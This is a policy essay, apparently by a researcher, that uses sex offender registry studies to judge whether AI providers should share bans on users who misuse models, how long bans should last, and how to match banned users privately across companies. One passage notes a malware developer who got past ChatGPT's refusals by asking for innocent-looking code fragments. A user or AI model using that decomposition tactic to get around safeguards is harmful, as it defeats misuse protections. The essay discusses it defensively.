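Defenders of registries make a good argument that arrest figures can hide a drop in crime. If a registry deters some crimes but also helps police solve more of the rest, the two effects can cancel out, and researchers will see no change in arrests even though fewer people are getting hurt.

There is some evidence that community notification helps police catch repeat offenders sooner. In an early study in Washington state, Schram and Milloy compared 90 offenders subject to the widest notification with 90 similar offenders released before the law took effect. About a fifth of each group committed another sex crime (19% and 22%), but police arrested the first group sooner. Earlier arrests can spare later victims, even if the share of offenders who are ever caught stays the same.

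David Bierie, a researcher at the US Marshals Service, argues that registries help police identify suspects and may deter some of the people listed. He thinks it is worth asking what good registries do if they work for some people some of the time. Zgoba and Mitchell accept that researchers should weigh these possible benefits, and suggest that states might get more from registries by focusing on the highest-risk offenders and shortening registration terms for the rest.

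The Justice Department has also commissioned reviews that cast doubt on the critics' research. The Library of Congress examined 28 documents for the department's SMART Office. Most were critical of registries, but many had flaws, such as no comparison group or conclusions too broad for a small sample. The review is limited as a rebuttal because its research cutoff was June 2019 and only seven of the documents in its section on reoffending address that subject, at least two of them about juveniles.

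Many critics believe that registries can increase reoffending by causing people to lose their jobs, homes and relationships. In an earlier review for the same library, *Sex Offender Registration and Notification Policies*, Flattery and Nöel (2020) assessed 27 publications on such harms and called the evidence as a whole "indeterminate". Many of the studies only asked registrants how the registry had affected them. The reviewers acknowledged that the harms may well be real, but said the studies had not shown that registration caused them. The theory that registries increase reoffending therefore needs better evidence too.

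### What to expect of AI bans

The registry research is a reason to doubt that putting people on a shared list would deter them much. Suppose that AI providers ban 1,000 fraudsters, of whom 100 would misuse another company's model if nobody shared the bans. If listing them had about the effect that the 15 remaining registry studies suggest, roughly 92 would still do so, though anything from 76 to 111 would fit the data. A company would therefore have little basis for promising that fear of being listed would greatly reduce repeat misuse.

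But a cross-provider ban can work without deterring anyone, because it takes away a tool, while a registry leaves people physically able to commit the same crime again. If a second company recognizes a banned fraudster and refuses the account, it prevents misuse through that account even if the fraudster is as determined as ever. The registry studies therefore cannot show that AI bans don't work. Without deterrence, a ban's effect depends on whether companies recognize banned users and how easily those users can find a substitute.

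Nearly all the offenders in these studies, registered or not, had already been convicted, and many had been to prison, so the research mostly measures what a registry adds to those punishments. For many people who misuse AI, a ban is the only consequence they will face, so it might have a larger effect on their behavior. But a ban is also a much lighter penalty than registration, and it is hard to say which difference matters more.

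South Carolina's fall in first-time arrests suggests that a shared ban could discourage misuse by some people who have never been banned, if they know about it. A student who wouldn't mind losing one account might hesitate to risk losing access to every major model. This is tentative because it rests mainly on one state's experience.

AI companies could test whether sharing bans reduces repeat misuse more easily than states can test whether registries reduce reoffending. They could share a random half of their bans for less dangerous misuse, keep the other half private, and have an independent party check later how many people in each group had misused another provider's model. The check would have to search equally hard for misuse in both groups. Otherwise, detecting more of the misuse by people whose bans were shared would make sharing look harmful.

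## Why police-only registration and public notification had different effects

The near-zero average effect of registries on reoffending may combine two effects that cancel out. Most studies treat registration and notification as one policy, so they cannot show whether one helps while the other does harm. *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* (Prescott and Rockoff, 2011) estimated the effects separately and found that giving offenders' details to the police reduced sex crimes by people on the registry. Making the details public seemed to increase those crimes but deterred people who weren't on the registry.

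AI companies face a similar choice between warning one another confidentially and jointly banning people. The study offers some support for confidential warnings, but later research hasn't confirmed its result for registration, and neither AI measure works exactly like its counterpart in the registry system.

### Four influences on crime

The study starts from a simple economic model, in which the number of offenses O that person i commits against victim j depends on four things:

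Oᵢⱼ = O(cᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ, fᵢ, uᵢ)

- c is the cost of reaching the victim, meaning the trouble it takes, apart from any punishment.
- p is the chance of punishment.
- f is the severity of the punishment.
- u is how attractive crime is compared with a lawful life.

Offenses fall when c, p or f rises, and increase when u rises. The cost (c) and the chance of punishment (p) depend on the victim as well as the offender, because attacking a neighbor carries different risks from attacking a stranger across town.

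Registration and notification change different terms, and they affect people on the registry differently from everyone else:

| | People on the registry | People not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Police-only registration | p rises, mostly for crimes near home, because local police can connect them to a known offender | f rises slightly, because a conviction now leads to closer police attention later |
| Public notification | c and p may rise near home, as neighbors keep their distance and watch. u also rises, because lawful life gets worse. f barely changes | f rises a lot, because a conviction now leads to public exposure |

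Under the model, registration should reduce reoffending, but notification could reduce or increase it. Notification makes neighbors wary, which makes crime harder, but registrants who lose a job, a home or friends because of it have less reason to obey the law. Prescott (2012) argues in *Do Sex Offender Registries Make Us Less Safe?* that the more life under notification resembles prison, the weaker the threat of being sent back. A registrant whose life is already lonely and unstable has less "to lose by committing these new crimes".

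### How registry size separates the effects

Police crime reports don't show whether an offender was on a registry, so Prescott and Rockoff used the number of people registered to separate a registry's effect on registrants from its effect on everyone else. When a registry opens with nobody on it, any effect on crime must come from people who fear being added. As more people are registered, the effect on registrants should grow, while the threat of being added stays about the same for everyone else.

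Researchers could compare state registries that started at different sizes. Michigan's 1995 law covered only people convicted or released from then on, so its registry started empty. Massachusetts applied its 1996 law to convictions going back to August 1981, and nearly 8,000 people were on the registry when it began.

The equation they estimated is, in simplified form:

crime = b₀R + b₁N + b₂(R × S) + b₃(N × S) + other influences

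R is 1 if the state has a registration law and 0 if it doesn't, and N works the same way for notification laws. S is the number of registrants per 10,000 people. The first two coefficients, b₀ and b₁, measure how the threat of each law affects people who aren't registered. The other two measure how crime changes with each additional registrant. The "other influences" include local income, unemployment, age structure and the rates of other crimes.

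The data came from an FBI database of crimes reported to police in 15 states between 1991 and 2005, though most of the states joined partway through. The researchers counted sex offenses by police agency and month. Monthly counts let them use the exact dates laws took effect, which they researched themselves because earlier studies had often got them wrong. Their study and three earlier ones all gave the same year for the start of registration in only 14 of 51 jurisdictions (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.).

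States mostly passed registration and notification laws after one or two notorious crimes or to meet federal deadlines, rather than in response to rising crime. This makes it easier to tell whether the laws affected crime or crime affected the laws.

### The results and the break-even point

Police in these states recorded an average of 9.17 sex offenses per 10,000 people a year. Prescott and Rockoff's main estimates, all per 10,000 people a year, are:

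- The threat of registration had no detectable effect on people who weren't registered. The estimate is 0.36 more offenses, which could easily be chance.
- Each additional registrant per 10,000 people reduced offenses by 0.098, or about 1.1%.
- The threat of notification reduced offenses by 1.17, or 12.8%.
- Under notification, each additional registrant per 10,000 people added 0.082 offenses.

The last three results are statistically significant. Together, they imply that notification works best when it covers few people. The threat of notification prevents 1.17 offenses however many people are on the registry, but notification adds 0.082 offenses for each registrant. It therefore causes more offenses than it prevents once the registry exceeds about 14 registrants per 10,000 people (1.171 ÷ 0.082).

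| Registrants per 10,000 people | Effect of registration alone | Further effect of notification | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.36 | −1.17 | −0.81 |
| 4.7 (a small registry) | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.88 |
| 14.3 (break-even) | −1.04 | 0 | −1.04 |
| 16 (the average) | −1.21 | +0.14 | −1.06 |

When a state has both laws, adding even thousands of people to its public website does little to reduce offenses. Each additional registrant prevents 0.098 offenses through registration but adds 0.082 through notification, a net reduction of 0.016. These opposing effects would explain why studies that combine the two laws tend to find no effect on reoffending.

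American registries have grown since then. NCMEC counted 972,000 registrants in 2024, or roughly 29 per 10,000 Americans, which is about twice the break-even number. In *Offenders and SORN Laws*, a review of later research, Agan and Prescott (2021) note that the public registries in almost every state are now far larger than the size at which the harm probably offsets the benefit.

The break-even figure of 14 is imprecise because it is the ratio of two uncertain estimates. For an average registry, notification's estimated increase of 0.14 offenses could easily be due to chance. When the researchers allowed each state its own steady trend in crime, the estimated deterrent effect of notification fell to 0.51 offenses and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated harm per registrant also fell, to 0.050, which moves the break-even point to about 10.

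### Who the victims were

The database also records the victim's relationship to the offender. Prescott and Rockoff sorted the offenses into three groups by whether the offender was "close" (family, partners and friends), "near" (neighbors, acquaintances and others the victim knew) or a stranger. If registration works by helping local police, it should mainly protect people whom the police can connect to a registered offender.

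Each additional registrant per 10,000 people reduced offenses against near victims by 0.041, which was statistically significant, and offenses against close victims by 0.025, which was not. Offenses against strangers increased by 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the data show no sign of the shift toward strangers that critics had feared.

Under notification, by contrast, offenses rose by between 0.6% and 0.8% for each additional registrant in all three victim groups. Notification should have protected neighbors and acquaintances the most, since they could learn something new from it. The even increase suggests that it made registrants more willing to commit crimes in general, without making neighbors any harder to attack. Prescott's explanation for why the warnings helped so little is that neighbors make up less than 5% of victims, and family and friends often already know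 about the conviction.

Although offenses didn't shift to strangers, they could still have shifted to other places, because an offender can have acquaintances in another town. Agan and Prescott found that after Maryland put its registry online, reported rapes and child molestation in Baltimore County fell in neighborhoods with many registrants but rose in neighborhoods with fewer.

### How reliable the findings are

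Victims report fewer than half of rapes and sexual assaults to the police, so a change in reporting can look like a change in crime. For example, parents who learn that an offender lives nearby may ask their children more questions and discover abuse that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Part of the increase under notification would then reflect better detection rather than more abuse. Prescott and Rockoff tested this explanation by comparing child molestation with rape, where a warning about a neighbor is less likely to affect reporting. Both increased by similar amounts per registrant, which is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

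They also checked six unrelated crimes, including car theft and fraud. If a general trend in crime had caused their results, these crimes should have shown the same pattern. Only two of the 24 estimates were statistically significant, and neither matched the results for sex offenses.

The measure of registry size is a bigger weakness. Historical counts were patchy, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the few they had for each state. They then assumed that each county's share of registrants was always the same as in August 2007. Registries also grow steadily, so anything else that changed steadily over the same years could look like an effect of registry size. The version of the analysis with state trends guards against this, and its results are weaker. The sample has only fifteen states, and Texas and Ohio already had both laws when their data began, so they can't be used to estimate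 how the threat affects unregistered people.

The method also assumes that potential offenders don't respond to the size of the registry. That seems reasonable, since few people know how many registrants their county has.

Registration is supposed to work by making punishment more likely, but it didn't detectably change the share of reported offenses that led to an arrest. The researchers argue that registrants may have avoided the crimes for which they were easiest to catch, which would have left the arrest rate unchanged. That is possible, but the study has no direct evidence that police caught more registrants.

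Later research supports the findings on notification better than those on registration. Agan and Prescott call the evidence that registration alone reduces reoffending "tentative". Agan found no such effect in a larger set of states, and a study of Harris County, Texas, found none either. Any reduction may also have been only a temporary response to a new kind of police monitoring. Researchers can no longer study registration on its own in the United States, because every state now also has a public website.

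Agan used the same method with different data and also found that notification deterred unregistered people and increased reoffending. The 12.8% reduction is close to the 11% fall in first-time arrests in South Carolina. A reanalysis of the South Carolina data found deterrence after the website opened, which the original study had not found. However, a large New York study found no overall fall in first-time offenses. It is also uncertain whether notification makes registrants more dangerous, because most studies that follow individual offenders find no change.

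### Confidential signals between AI companies

A confidential signal from one company's safety team to another's would resemble police-only registration. It would make detection more likely, because the second company could examine the account more closely. The user could still use AI for lawful purposes, so they would still have a reason to behave.

If the registration result carries over to AI, warnings between companies should reduce misuse where the second company can connect an account to the person the warning is about, and do little elsewhere. Similarly, in the victim data, registration seemed to protect acquaintances of known offenders but not strangers.

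Signals shared between AI companies would probably deter less than registration did, because registrants know the police have their details, while a banned fraudster may not know that one company has warned another. The signal can still help the second company catch the fraud. Companies could deter more fraudsters by telling banned users that they share signals, but that would also encourage some to disguise themselves better. A fraudster who knows about the sharing can also switch to a service outside the arrangement far more easily than an offender can find a new kind of victim.

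### When a banned user has nothing left to lose

A ban by every provider would resemble the penalties that come with public notification. It would be a harsh threat to people who still have accounts, but it would leave people already banned with little reason to behave.

Suppose a translator earns an extra $500 a month by using AI models and could make $60 by having one write phishing emails. If there is a one-in-five chance of getting caught, and the penalty is a month without AI, the expected loss is $100, so the fraud isn't worth it. After a permanent ban by every provider, the $500 is gone whether or not the translator commits fraud. They might get hold of an account in someone else's name, but a provider that finds out will close it even if they have used it only for translation. Avoiding fraud now does little to protect their income, so the $60 looks more attractive.

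A provider can avoid this problem by banning the translator and confidentially alerting the other providers. The translator would still have accounts elsewhere, and would lose them by trying the same thing again.

The comparison with public notification is limited because a private AI ban rarely does as much damage as public exposure, although a programmer could lose work or a student could fall behind. Banning someone from every provider would therefore weaken their incentive to behave without adding most of the hardship that may push registrants toward crime. Publishing the names of banned users would add more of that hardship.

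### Does taking away the tool make up for it?

One objection is that a banned person's incentives don't matter if they can't use the AI systems. In the model, losing access could raise the cost of misuse, c, far more than notification raises the cost of crime.

Public notification depends on many people acting on a warning. Prescott points out that potential victims must receive the information and be able to protect themselves, and that the offender must find it hard to reach someone else who hasn't heard. A cross-provider ban needs only a few companies to recognize a person and refuse them. If they can't reliably recognize the person, the ban is easy to evade and may be worse than a signal.

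For example, suppose that 100 people have been banned by one company, and that 40 of them would misuse another company's model if they could still get an account there under closer monitoring. If all the companies exclude them instead, some will get around the ban. Suppose that 60% of those who do so go on to misuse a model, because they have less to lose:

- If the ban keeps out 50 people, the other 50 commit 30 cases of misuse, fewer than the original 40.
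- If it keeps out only 20, the other 80 commit 48 cases, which is more.

With these made-up numbers, the ban has to keep out at least a third of the people to do any good. Someone who switches to an open-weight model counts as getting around it.

The ban can only make things worse if it leads people who would otherwise have behaved to misuse AI. That is plausible for petty fraud, where a user might weigh a small gain against losing a useful account. It is much less plausible for someone trying to make a biological weapon, who would not be deterred by the prospect of losing a chatbot. For the most dangerous users, taking away the tool therefore matters more than preserving their incentive to behave. This fits Prescott and Rockoff's advice that states register most sex offenders with the police but notify the public about only a small subset.

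### Do potential misusers know about the threat?

A universal ban might also discourage people who have never been banned, as notification seems to discourage first-time offenders. But notification's 12.8% effect is unusually large for a harsher penalty. More severe punishment generally does little to reduce crime, much less than raising the chance that offenders get caught.

Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews evidence on the effects of harsher penalties. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida hardly changed their behavior when they turned 18 and became subject to the harsher adult courts. In a national survey, young men put the chance of jail for car theft about 5 percentage points higher once they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes. Under California's "three strikes" law, arrests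 were about 20% lower among people facing a third strike, but the law imposed prison terms of 25 years or more.

More visible policing had clearer results. In a randomized experiment, doubling police patrols at high-crime spots reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. In another experiment, people paid overdue court fines when they faced an imminent threat of even a short time in jail. Nagin concludes that a penalty need only be "sufficiently costly" to deter, and that lengthening an already long sentence adds little or no deterrence.

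Public notification may deter potential offenders more than a longer sentence would because of the shame involved. Agan and Prescott suggest that a potential offender may hardly distinguish between 10 and 12 years in prison but would dread being publicly known as a sex offender. A confidential AI ban involves no such shame, since friends and employers need never know about it, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce first-time misuse by anything like 12.8%.

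If AI penalties deter misuse the way prison sentences deter crime, the first penalty matters most. Losing an account a user relies on may be enough to discourage casual misuse, and lengthening a cross-provider ban from one year to life would probably add little deterrence.

Many potential misusers probably wouldn't know about a universal ban. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) says that harsher sentences fail to deter crime partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Sex offender registries have had decades of news coverage, yet Letourneau and colleagues suggest that some adults don't realize that less serious offenses can put them on one. AI companies' arrangements for sharing information are much less well known. Few users are likely to have read the clause about "industry peers" in OpenAI's privacy policy, let alone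 changed their plans because of it.

Publicity would have a limited effect, because perceived risk explains only a small part of people's behavior. Tyler (2024) cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in behavior.

A provider could instead make detection more noticeable. The National Institute of Justice says that the sight of a police officer is more likely to influence a criminal than a new law with tougher penalties. The closest equivalent on an AI service is an immediate warning that the company has noticed a suspicious request. If the evidence from policing applies, such a warning could deter more people than a lifetime ban described in the terms of service. The warning would have to be true. Agan and Prescott point out that potential offenders may return to their old behavior once they realize that a law has changed little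 in practice. Users who evade a supposedly universal ban can quickly tell others how.

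## How much harm past offenders account for, and how long a ban should last

Apart from discouraging newcomers, a list of offenders can only affect people already on it. In New York, people with an earlier conviction for a sex crime account for about 4% of sex crime arrests. If AI misuse follows that pattern, even an effective shared ban list could prevent very little of it. The list could prevent much more if a few persistent offenders do most of the damage.

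Registry research is also relevant to how long a ban should last. Sex offenders who commit no new offenses become less of a risk over time, yet many remain on the registry for life.

### Most arrests are of people with no record

In *Does a Watched Pot Boil?*, Sandler, Freeman and Socia counted New York's sex crime arrests month by month from 1986 to 2006. Police made an average of 641 arrests a month for crimes that lead to registration, and only 26 of these (4.1%) were of people who already had a conviction for such a crime. The share was almost the same for rape and 5.9% for child molestation.

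The researchers also tested whether arrests changed after the state's registry law took effect in January 1996. They found no significant change in total, first-time or repeat arrests. But the test of total arrests could hardly have detected an effect on repeat offenders, because its margin of error works out at about 62 arrests a month either way, and stopping every repeat offender would have prevented only 26. The separate test of repeat arrests is fairer and shows almost no change, though a drop of a fifth would also fit the data.

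Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Only 41% of the people arrested were convicted of a registrable sex crime during those 21 years, and many sex crimes never lead to an arrest. The 4% figure is too low if people with a record have learned to avoid arrest, and too high if police suspect them first.

The share with a prior conviction is larger among the most dangerous offenders. Petrosino (1999), in *Public Safety Potential of Megan's Law in Massachusetts*, examined the files of 136 sex offenders in a maximum-security institution, whom clinicians had diagnosed as habitual or compulsive. Of these, 36 (27%) already had a conviction that would have put them on the state's registry before their latest crime. But 24 of the 36 then attacked family, friends or coworkers, and only 12 attacked strangers. Assuming a registry that worked perfectly, Petrosino estimated that police warnings could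 have reached the victim in six of the 12 stranger cases, or 4% of the 136.

An AI ban wouldn't lose cases in the same way, because it doesn't depend on warning a victim. But like a registry, it applies only to people who have been caught before, in this case by a company.

### The most a list can prevent

The harm that a shared ban prevents by blocking people is roughly

H × s × r × (1 − d)

- H is the total harm from misuse.
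- s is the share of it that people on the list would cause if nobody blocked them.
- r is the share of their attempts that companies recognize and block.
- d is the share of the blocked harm that happens anyway by other means, such as an open-weight model.

Since r is at most 1 and d is at least 0, the result is at most H × s. Blocking the listed people therefore can't prevent more than their share of the harm.

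Suppose there are 1,000 equally harmful cases of misuse a year, companies recognize 60% of the attempts by banned people, and half of the blocked misuse happens elsewhere. The table compares a share close to New York's with one close to Petrosino's:

| | Listed people cause 5% | Listed people cause 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases they would cause (the ceiling) | 50 | 300 |
| Cases that companies block | 30 | 180 |
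| Cases prevented altogether | 15 | 90 |

If past offenders account for 5% of cases, recognizing every one of them would only raise the number of cases prevented from 15 to 25. Deterring newcomers could easily matter more. The other 950 cases come from people who have never been on the list, and deterring just 2% of those cases would prevent 19.

The most a ban list could prevent depends on the share of harm that listed people cause, which can be much larger than their share of cases. If they cause only 5% of cases but each case does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, they account for about a third of the harm. A list of persistent fraudsters might therefore be worthwhile even if nearly all bans are of first-time violators.

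Companies could also raise the ceiling by listing more people. *Recidivism of Sex Offenders Released from State Prison* (Alper and Durose, 2019), a Justice Department study, followed prisoners released by 30 states in 2005. Its figures imply that the 20,195 people who had just served time for rape or sexual assault made up about 15% of those later arrested for such a crime. Adding prisoners who had served time for something else but had an earlier arrest for a sex crime would raise the share to about 32%. But the list would grow to 46,144 people, and some of the added people's earlier arrests may not have led to convictions. Both shares are higher than New York's because the study only counts crimes by released prisoners. AI companies would face a similar choice if they considered sharing suspicions as well as confirmed violations.

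### How risk falls over time

People with a record can account for a small share of the harm and still be riskier than average. In the same study, police arrested 7.7% of the released sex offenders for another sex crime within nine years, compared with 2.3% of other released prisoners, but the sex offenders were less likely to be arrested for any crime at all (67% versus 84%).

More than half of the sex offenders' new sex crime arrests came in the first three years after release, when 4.4% were arrested. Another 1.9% were first arrested in the next three years, and 1.4% in the three after that. The drop was especially sharp for people aged 24 or younger at release, of whom 9.4% were arrested for a new sex crime within three years but only another 2.4% in the following six. Some of this decline may be due to people returning to prison, where they had less opportunity to offend. Alper and Durose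 had no data on how long people spent there.

For *How Public Registries Obscure Sexual Recidivism Risk*, Hanson, Marquez Alcala and Prescott (2025) obtained records of all 45,145 people on Michigan's registry through a lawsuit against the state, in which they were expert witnesses for the registrants. Counting only time outside prison, they found that about 5% of those released in the late 1990s were convicted of another sex crime within five years, roughly 7% within ten, 9% within 15 and 10% within 20. Earlier research that they cite found that a person's risk halves, on average, with every five years in the community without a new sex crime.

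The researchers estimate that between 47% and 57% of Michigan's registrants outside prison are now no more likely to commit a sex crime than men in general, about 2% of whom do so in their lifetime. This estimate is less certain than the reconviction rates because most registrants had no individual risk score, so the researchers assumed that their initial risks were typical of sex offenders elsewhere. All these figures omit crimes that nobody reported.

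Risk falls over time because people change as they get older and because the most dangerous offenders tend to reoffend early. Suppose that 20 of 100 offenders have a 20% chance of reoffending each year and the other 80 have a 1% chance. The average risk in the first year is 4.8%. After ten years, most of the dangerous group have reoffended, and the average risk among those who have not reoffended is about 1.5%, even though no individual's risk has changed.

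### The 80% figure

American courts have often assumed that the risk is much higher and doesn't fade. In 2002, the Supreme Court's main opinion in *McKune v. Lile*, a case about a prison treatment program, mentioned an estimate that as many as 80% of untreated sex offenders commit further crimes, and called the risk "frightening and high". The court repeated the phrase a year later when it upheld Alaska's registry.

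*Frightening and High* (Ellman and Ellman, 2015) traced the 80% figure to its source. The court had cited a 1988 Justice Department handbook, which relied on a 1986 article in the popular magazine *Psychology Today* that stated the figure in one sentence and gave no evidence. A counselor who ran a treatment program in an Oregon prison co-wrote the article, and he was contrasting untreated offenders with those who completed his program. By 2015 the phrase "frightening and high" had appeared in 91 court opinions.

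Ellman and Ellman compare the 80% figure with a pooled analysis of 21 studies covering 7,740 sex offenders. Among those rated high-risk at release, about 20% committed another sex crime within five years and 32% within 15. None of those who went 16 years without another sex crime committed one later. But researchers followed only 61 of them for another five years or more, so a true rate of up to about 5% over five years would also fit, which is still far below 80%.

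### What this means for lifetime entries

When risk falls, each additional year on a list achieves less. The table applies Michigan's approximate reconviction rates to 1,000 people and compares the new convictions in each period with the time those people spend on the registry.

| Years since release | People newly convicted of another sex crime | Years of listing per new conviction |
|---|---|---|
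| 0–5 | 50 | 100 |
| 5–10 | 20 | 250 |
| 10–15 | 20 | 250 |
| 15–20 | 10 | 500 |

Even if a registry prevented all of these crimes, preventing one in the last period would take five times as many years of listing as preventing one in the first. The old entries also make the list less useful. In Michigan, 31% of registrants outside prison had gone at least 20 years without a new sex crime, and someone who looks up a neighbor on the website can't easily tell these registrants from the dangerous minority.

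States often base the length of registration on the seriousness of the crime, which is a poor guide to whether the person will reoffend. In Michigan, 70% of registrants outside prison are in the top tier and must register for life. Among people with risk scores, only 28% of the top tier had an above-average risk, compared with 63% of the lowest tier. The real difference is probably smaller, because the scores came from people who had been in prison, and those imprisoned for a lowest-tier crime may be riskier than others in that tier. But an AI company that bans people for longer after worse violations could make the same mistake, because the seriousness of a first violation is a better guide to how bad a second would be than to how likely it is.

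Lifetime registration is also hard to undo. An Oregon court ruled in 2024 that the state had to consider registrants' present risk, including their years without an offense. The legislature changed the law the next year so that officials could keep using registrants' risk at the time of release. One reason is that people accept very little risk from sex offenders. Hanson and colleagues cite a study in which 54% of jurors thought a 1% chance of another sex crime was enough to justify confining someone for life.

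### When should an AI ban end?

For ordinary misuse, the registry evidence favors bans that expire. But AI companies can't copy the registry figures and let people back after five or ten years without a known offense, because a clean record is weaker evidence during a ban. Most registrants live in the community and could commit another crime, so a clean record is evidence that they are less likely to reoffend. A company would see the same clean record for a banned user who stayed away and had no account to misuse as for one who evaded the ban and may be misusing an account under another name.

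A company could learn more by letting people back with a limited account that it monitors closely, because six months of normal use would be better evidence than five years of absence. Normal use wouldn't be proof, since careful offenders can make their requests look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a malware developer who asked ChatGPT for innocent-looking pieces of code after it had refused more obviously malicious requests.

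The right length also depends on how much harm another violation would do. Suppose an account is worth $600 a year to its user and another fraud would cost victims $20,000. A fully effective ban does more good than harm as long as the chance of fraud is above 3% a year. If the chance starts at 12% and halves every five years, as the risk of sex crimes roughly does, the ban should last ten years. If the chance starts at 3%, the ban would hardly be worth imposing for its preventive effect alone.

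If the violation was an attempt to build a biological weapon that could do $1 billion of damage, the same calculation would justify a ban until the annual chance fell below about one in 1.7 million. No company could show that someone's risk was that low. A lifetime ban is therefore easier to defend for a few catastrophic kinds of misuse than as a general rule.

### What is known about repeat misuse of AI

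OpenAI's threat reports show that some banned groups come back, but not how often. One of the seven case studies in the October 2025 report covers "Stop News", an influence operation, probably from Russia, that OpenAI labels "recidivist". OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so we can't infer that one in seven of all cases involves repeat offenders. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), OpenAI's case study of users apparently linked to the Chinese government, describes its evidence as a selection of the accounts banned and a "limited snapshot".

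In an example from the same October report, OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called "A2Z" in 2024, and Anthropic disrupted another operation in 2025. OpenAI linked the second operation to the same group after reading Anthropic's public report. A confidential warning between the companies might have revealed the connection sooner. But the ban may not be why the group used Anthropic's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that such groups may use several models for different parts of their work.

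OpenAI says it shared "relevant indicators" with industry partners after closing the malware developer's accounts, but it doesn't name the partners or say whether any of them develop AI.

Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans in half a year can't fill the gap, because one person can open many accounts.

### One-time violators, professionals and states

A single figure for repeat misuse would hide large differences between users. A teenager who asks for help with a phishing email on a dare may never try again, even without a ban. The registry figures for young offenders suggest that any remaining risk could fall quickly, although sex crimes are very different from AI misuse. For people like this, a short ban probably achieves most of what a long one would.

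Professional criminals have less reason to stop as long as the work pays, so their risk of reoffending may stay high for years. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia, using an automated chatbot and prompts typed by hand. If an AI provider bans someone who works for a business like this, the business can hire someone else.

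Some of those workers may not be there by choice. In another scam operation, OpenAI found conversations that mentioned detention, escape attempts and people trafficked into the work. It couldn't establish what had happened to any particular person. A lifetime ban on everyone who used the accounts could therefore punish some trafficking victims while the organizers recruit replacements.

The risk from state-backed groups may not fall over time, because an agency's goals can outlast any employee. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes fraudulent job applications, possibly linked to North Korea, that resembled a scheme OpenAI had disrupted a few months earlier. Some of the people involved may have been contractors, including in the United States. Blocking those contractors by name would do little to stop the next campaign if the core group hired new ones.

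When an organization misuses AI, the most harm a ban list could prevent depends on whether it lists people or operations. If a scam company replaces its staff after every ban, a list of people would record almost no repeat misuse, while a list of operations would show the same company returning repeatedly. AI providers might do better to share a group's payment details, websites and methods, and to delete each item when it stops being useful.

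### The figures companies would have to publish

To work out how much a shared list could achieve and how long entries should stay on it, outsiders would need figures that separate serious misuse from ordinary breaches of terms:

- The number of distinct people and operations banned for each kind of serious misuse, as well as the number of accounts.
- How many of them the company had banned before, how many another company had banned, and how much of the harm they caused.
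- The time between the earlier ban and the new misuse, and whether the person had regained access legitimately or evaded the ban.
- How many people the company let back in, how long it monitored them, and how many broke the rules again. It would also need to give the rate for comparable users who had never been banned.

Companies would also have to estimate how many returning users they miss. They could ask testers to open new accounts after a mock ban and count how many they recognize. If a company recognized 40% of the testers and linked 8% of its serious cases to an earlier ban, the true share would be about 20%. It could be higher, because professional criminals are probably better at hiding than testers are.

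## Recognizing a banned person at another company

A company can enforce another company's ban only if it can recognize the banned person among its new customers. Providers struggle with this even on their own services. OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. It did not learn that she had a second account until February 2026, after she had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and the police had released her name.

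American police can recognize people more easily than AI companies can, because police hold registrants' fingerprints and DNA, while an AI provider often has little more than an email address. Even so, police lose track of some registrants' addresses, and New York had only partial success in matching registrants with their social media accounts.

### What a provider can match

If a company bans the owner of an email address and the same address turns up at a second company, the two accounts almost certainly belong to the same person. But anyone can get a new email address for free, so a list of addresses mostly identifies people who make no effort to hide.

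Other identifiers are harder to change, but many of them cover more than one person:

| Identifier | What it identifies | Whom it misses | Whom it catches by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | A mailbox | Anyone with a second address | Few people, unless someone hijacked the account |
| Phone number | A phone line | Anyone with a second number | The next owner, when a phone company reissues the number |
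| Payment card | An account at a bank | Anyone who pays another way | Relatives who share the card, or the victim of its theft |
| Device | A phone or computer | Anyone with a second device | Family members, library users and second-hand buyers |
| IP address | An internet connection | Anyone who connects from elsewhere | Everyone in the same household, office or dormitory |
| Identity document | A legal identity | Anyone the first company never asked for one | The victim of identity theft |
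| Face | A person's appearance | Anyone the first company never photographed | People who look alike |

A provider can reduce mistakes by combining identifiers. Two accounts that share a payment card and a computer are more likely to have the same owner than two that share only an internet connection, though they could belong to a married couple.

Combining identifiers works best against organizations, which leave far more traces to compare than a lone user who returns under a new name. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company linked thousands of accounts to three Chinese AI developers, partly through shared payment methods and synchronized activity. In some cases, other companies had seen the same groups on their own services, which helped confirm who the groups were.

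### Comparing lists without revealing them

Two companies can compare their records without sharing customers' details in readable form. Each company first puts its identifiers in a standard format, for example by removing spaces from email addresses and making them lowercase. It then hashes each identifier into a code. The same text always gives the same code, even a slight change to the text gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to work out the text from the code. The companies compare the codes, and a reviewer at the second company should check any match before closing an account.

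Plain hashing does little to hide phone numbers. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a single graphics card can calculate more than a billion hashes a second. Anyone who receives a list of hashed phone numbers can therefore recover the whole list in about ten seconds by hashing every possible number.

A better method, called *private set intersection*, uses two secret numbers. Suppose company A has a ban list and a secret number a, and company B has a secret number b and wants to check a new customer. H(x) is the hash of an identifier x, treated as a number. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work out a secret number from the results.

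1. A raises the hash of every identifier on its list to the power a and sends the results, H(x)ᵃ, to B.
2. B raises the hash of the new customer's identifier, y, to the power b and sends H(y)ᵇ to A.
3. A raises that to the power a and returns H(y)ᵃᵇ.
4. B raises every value on A's list to the power b, which gives H(x)ᵃᵇ. If one of these equals H(y)ᵃᵇ, the new customer is on the list.

B learns whether this customer is on the list and nothing about the other people on it. A learns that B checked someone, but not whom. B could still submit anyone's address, so A would have to limit the number of checks and audit them.

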